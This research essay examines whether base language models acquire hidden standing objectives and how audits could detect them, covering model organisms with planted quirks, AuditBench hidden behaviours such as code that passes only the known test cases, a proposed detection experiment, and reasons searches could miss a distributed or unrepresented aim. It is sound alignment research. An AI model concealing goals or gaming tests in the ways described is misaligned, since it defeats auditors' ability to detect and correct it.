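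How researchers plant a behaviour also affects what their tools find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, compared 19 small models with harmless planted quirks. They used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to a middle layer's activations to show which words those activations favour. The lens revealed the quirk better in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. But models trained on documents could carry traces of the quirk in their activations even on unrelated text, which makes them unrealistically easy to investigate. The success rate on planted objectives could therefore be higher or lower than the rate on objectives that arise naturally.

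None of these audits used a model trained only on next-token prediction. AuditBench started from an instruction-tuned model and told it in every conversation that it was a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, so the hidden behaviours belong to a character. An investigator who detects them has found a represented goal or a habit. Nobody has yet measured how well the same tools find an aim that persists in a base model when the character changes.

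### A proposed experiment

In a proposed experiment, researchers would train small base models from scratch on artificial text, so that they know exactly what goals the text's authors had.

Researchers would create two collections of documents. In the first, programs with goals write letters, speeches, game records and so on, choosing each sentence for its effect on those goals. The goals vary widely, but most of the programs also share the goal of making the same fictional town prosper. In the second collection, programs without goals reproduce how often each sentence follows the previous two in the first collection. Both collections also include the same weather tables and lottery results, which are not written to serve any goal. In half of the lottery results, chosen at random, the winner comes from the town.

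The researchers would train some models on each collection normally and others with myopic training, which stops losses on later tokens from adjusting earlier computations. If a target shared across documents appeared only in the normally trained models, the pressure to prepare for later tokens would be a likely cause.

The models should predict about equally well, or differences in skill could look like differences in aims. Because the second collection may be harder to predict, the researchers should subtract the unpredictability of the text, H(p), from each model's loss and match what remains. They can calculate H(p) from the true probabilities, which the programs supply. For example, if H(p) is 1.20 nats for one collection and 1.50 for the other, models with losses of 1.25 and 1.55 are equally good, since both losses are 0.05 nats above H(p). Myopic models usually learn less, so the fair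 comparison for them may be an ordinary model from earlier in its training.

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) stresses that networks that perform equally well can differ internally, so the experiment would need several models of each kind, trained from different random initial weights.

Researchers who don't know which model is which would then look for a direction in the activations that favours the same outcome in several kinds of document, and test it on the remaining kinds. The lottery is the most important test. An accurate model should give the town a probability of 0.5 whatever the surrounding text, and the training data should contain enough lottery results to make that clear. If irrelevant differences in wording move the probability by about 5 percentage points, averaging over 225 wordings reduces the standard error to a third of a point, small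 enough to detect a tilt of one point.

Removing the target would help show whether it is a standing objective. If it represents what the letter writers want, removing it should make the model worse at predicting their letters and leave its lottery predictions unchanged. If it is a standing objective that overrides accurate prediction, removing it should make the model better at predicting the lottery.

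The researchers would first have to show that their search works. They could train more models with a small extra loss term that favours the town in every kind of document, and vary the size of that term. The search should detect the effect of the larger terms, and the size at which it starts to miss the effect would be its detection limit.

If the lottery tilted only after training on goal-directed authors, that would support Russell's suggestion that models absorb goals from the people they imitate. If the tilt appeared with both collections, the authors' planning wouldn't explain it. The cause might be that even the second collection mentions the town's success more often than its failure. If the tilt towards the town appeared only in text by authors who want it to prosper, that would fit the view that the goal belongs to those authors. Any of these results would be limited evidence about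 large language models, because the experiment uses small models and artificial text.

### What a negative result would mean

How much a failed search counts against a standing objective depends on how likely the search was to find one if it existed. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has such an objective, and a method that never raises false alarms then finds nothing. If the method catches 58% of objectives, like the best tool in AuditBench, the probability falls to 4.5%. The average success rate on the hardest group of models in that benchmark was 22.2%, which would lower the probability only to 8%. A method that caught 99% would lower it to about 0.1%.

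These figures may be too high. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations, so a planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that emerged across the whole network.

A sparse autoencoder might have no feature for the objective. If the objective affects one token in a billion, a billion training activations would include about one example of it, and a feature for it would hardly improve the reconstruction. The autoencoder may also combine the objective with unrelated subjects in one feature, as one did with exploiting reward models and chemistry. Even a clearly relevant feature may not lead an investigator to the objective. One AuditBench model secretly wrote code that passed only the known test cases, and the tools surfaced features about competitive programming, but the investigator still asked general questions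 about puzzles and code and usually missed the behaviour.

The aim might also be spread over many components. Suppose a thousand components together raise a probability from 0.5 to 0.6, each adding the same amount to the log-odds. Removing any one of them would lower the probability by only about 0.0001, which a researcher testing them one at a time would dismiss as noise. Removing large groups could reveal the effect, but there are far too many possible groups to try them all.

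A model may have an objective without representing the outcome. For example, a model might slightly favour the more cheerful of two continuations at every step of a story. Its stories would tend to end happily even though nothing in the network represented a happy ending. Researchers might find the objective by looking for the preference at each step, but not by looking for a representation of the ending.

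Circuit tracing could in principle show such a mechanism at work, but a standing objective has to appear across many unrelated prompts, and each prompt would need its own graph. At one hour per graph, a person would need about half a working year to interpret the graphs for a thousand prompts. With current methods, most of those graphs would probably give little insight.

A negative result would be most useful with a stated detection limit, for example that the search would have found any aim that shifts predictions by at least one percentage point in at least one context in a thousand. The search could still have missed aims that affect predictions less often.

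### The missing theory

Experiments can examine only some models and some texts. A general answer would require a theorem for calculating how likely training is to produce a network with an inner objective, given the training data, the architecture and the next-token loss. It would also require a definition of "objective" that researchers can check against a network's weights.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that such a definition is possible. They argue that two systems can pursue the same goal through entirely different mechanisms, and that part of a goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse may be looking for cheese even though all it represents is something yellow. They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that classifiers given the raw weights did no better than chance at identifying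 which task a network had learned.

This experiment is weaker than the philosophical argument. A classifier might fail on raw weights partly because the same function can appear in many arrangements. Ten hidden neurons can be put in 3.6 million orders without changing what a network computes. Comparing the networks' outputs on the same inputs would probably reveal the task easily. The experiment does show that a definition can't refer to particular weights in particular places. It would have to describe relations that survive such rearrangements, such as one part of the network representing an outcome and other parts selecting words according to whether they lead to it.

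*Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (Kapelko, 2026) gives a formal definition of agency for detecting inner optimisers. It measures how close a system is to an ideal agent that balances curiosity with empowerment, meaning control over its surroundings. Kapelko concludes that agency is likely to emerge spontaneously in large models. A general definition gives little support for that conclusion, and this one fits next-token training poorly because a model trained on fixed text has no control over what it reads next.

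The theorem that Bengio and colleagues published in 2026 comes closer to what is needed, because it bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. But they define danger by the harm that follows from the predictor's answers. An inner optimiser and an unlucky pattern of errors count as equally dangerous if they cause the same harm, so the theorem can't establish whether a network has an objective. It also applies to their proposed predictor, not to base models.

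Singular learning theory, a mathematical account of learning in models such as neural networks, tackles the link between data and what a network learns. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use it to explain why training might prefer a simple solution to a more accurate one. After *n* examples, the cost of a solution is approximately

n × loss + λ × ln n

where λ measures the solution's complexity and lower total cost means higher probability. The loss term grows faster, so accuracy wins eventually, but a simpler solution can win until then.

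If the network with the aim that adds 5 × 10⁻⁹ nats to the average loss were also simpler, with a λ lower by 1,000, it would have the lower cost until *n*/ln *n* reached 1,000 / (5 × 10⁻⁹) = 2 × 10¹¹. If each token counts as an independent example, that happens after about 6 trillion tokens, which is comparable to a large training run. If the aim required extra machinery instead, the network would be both more complex and less accurate, so its cost would be higher at every *n*.

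The formula describes Bayesian inference, and gradient descent may not follow it. In one experiment that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite, small transformers did first approach a simple general solution and later move to a more complex one that memorised the data. Nobody has calculated whether a language model with a standing objective would be simpler or more complex than one without, and the formula can't be used to find out until there is a way to recognise an objective in the weights.
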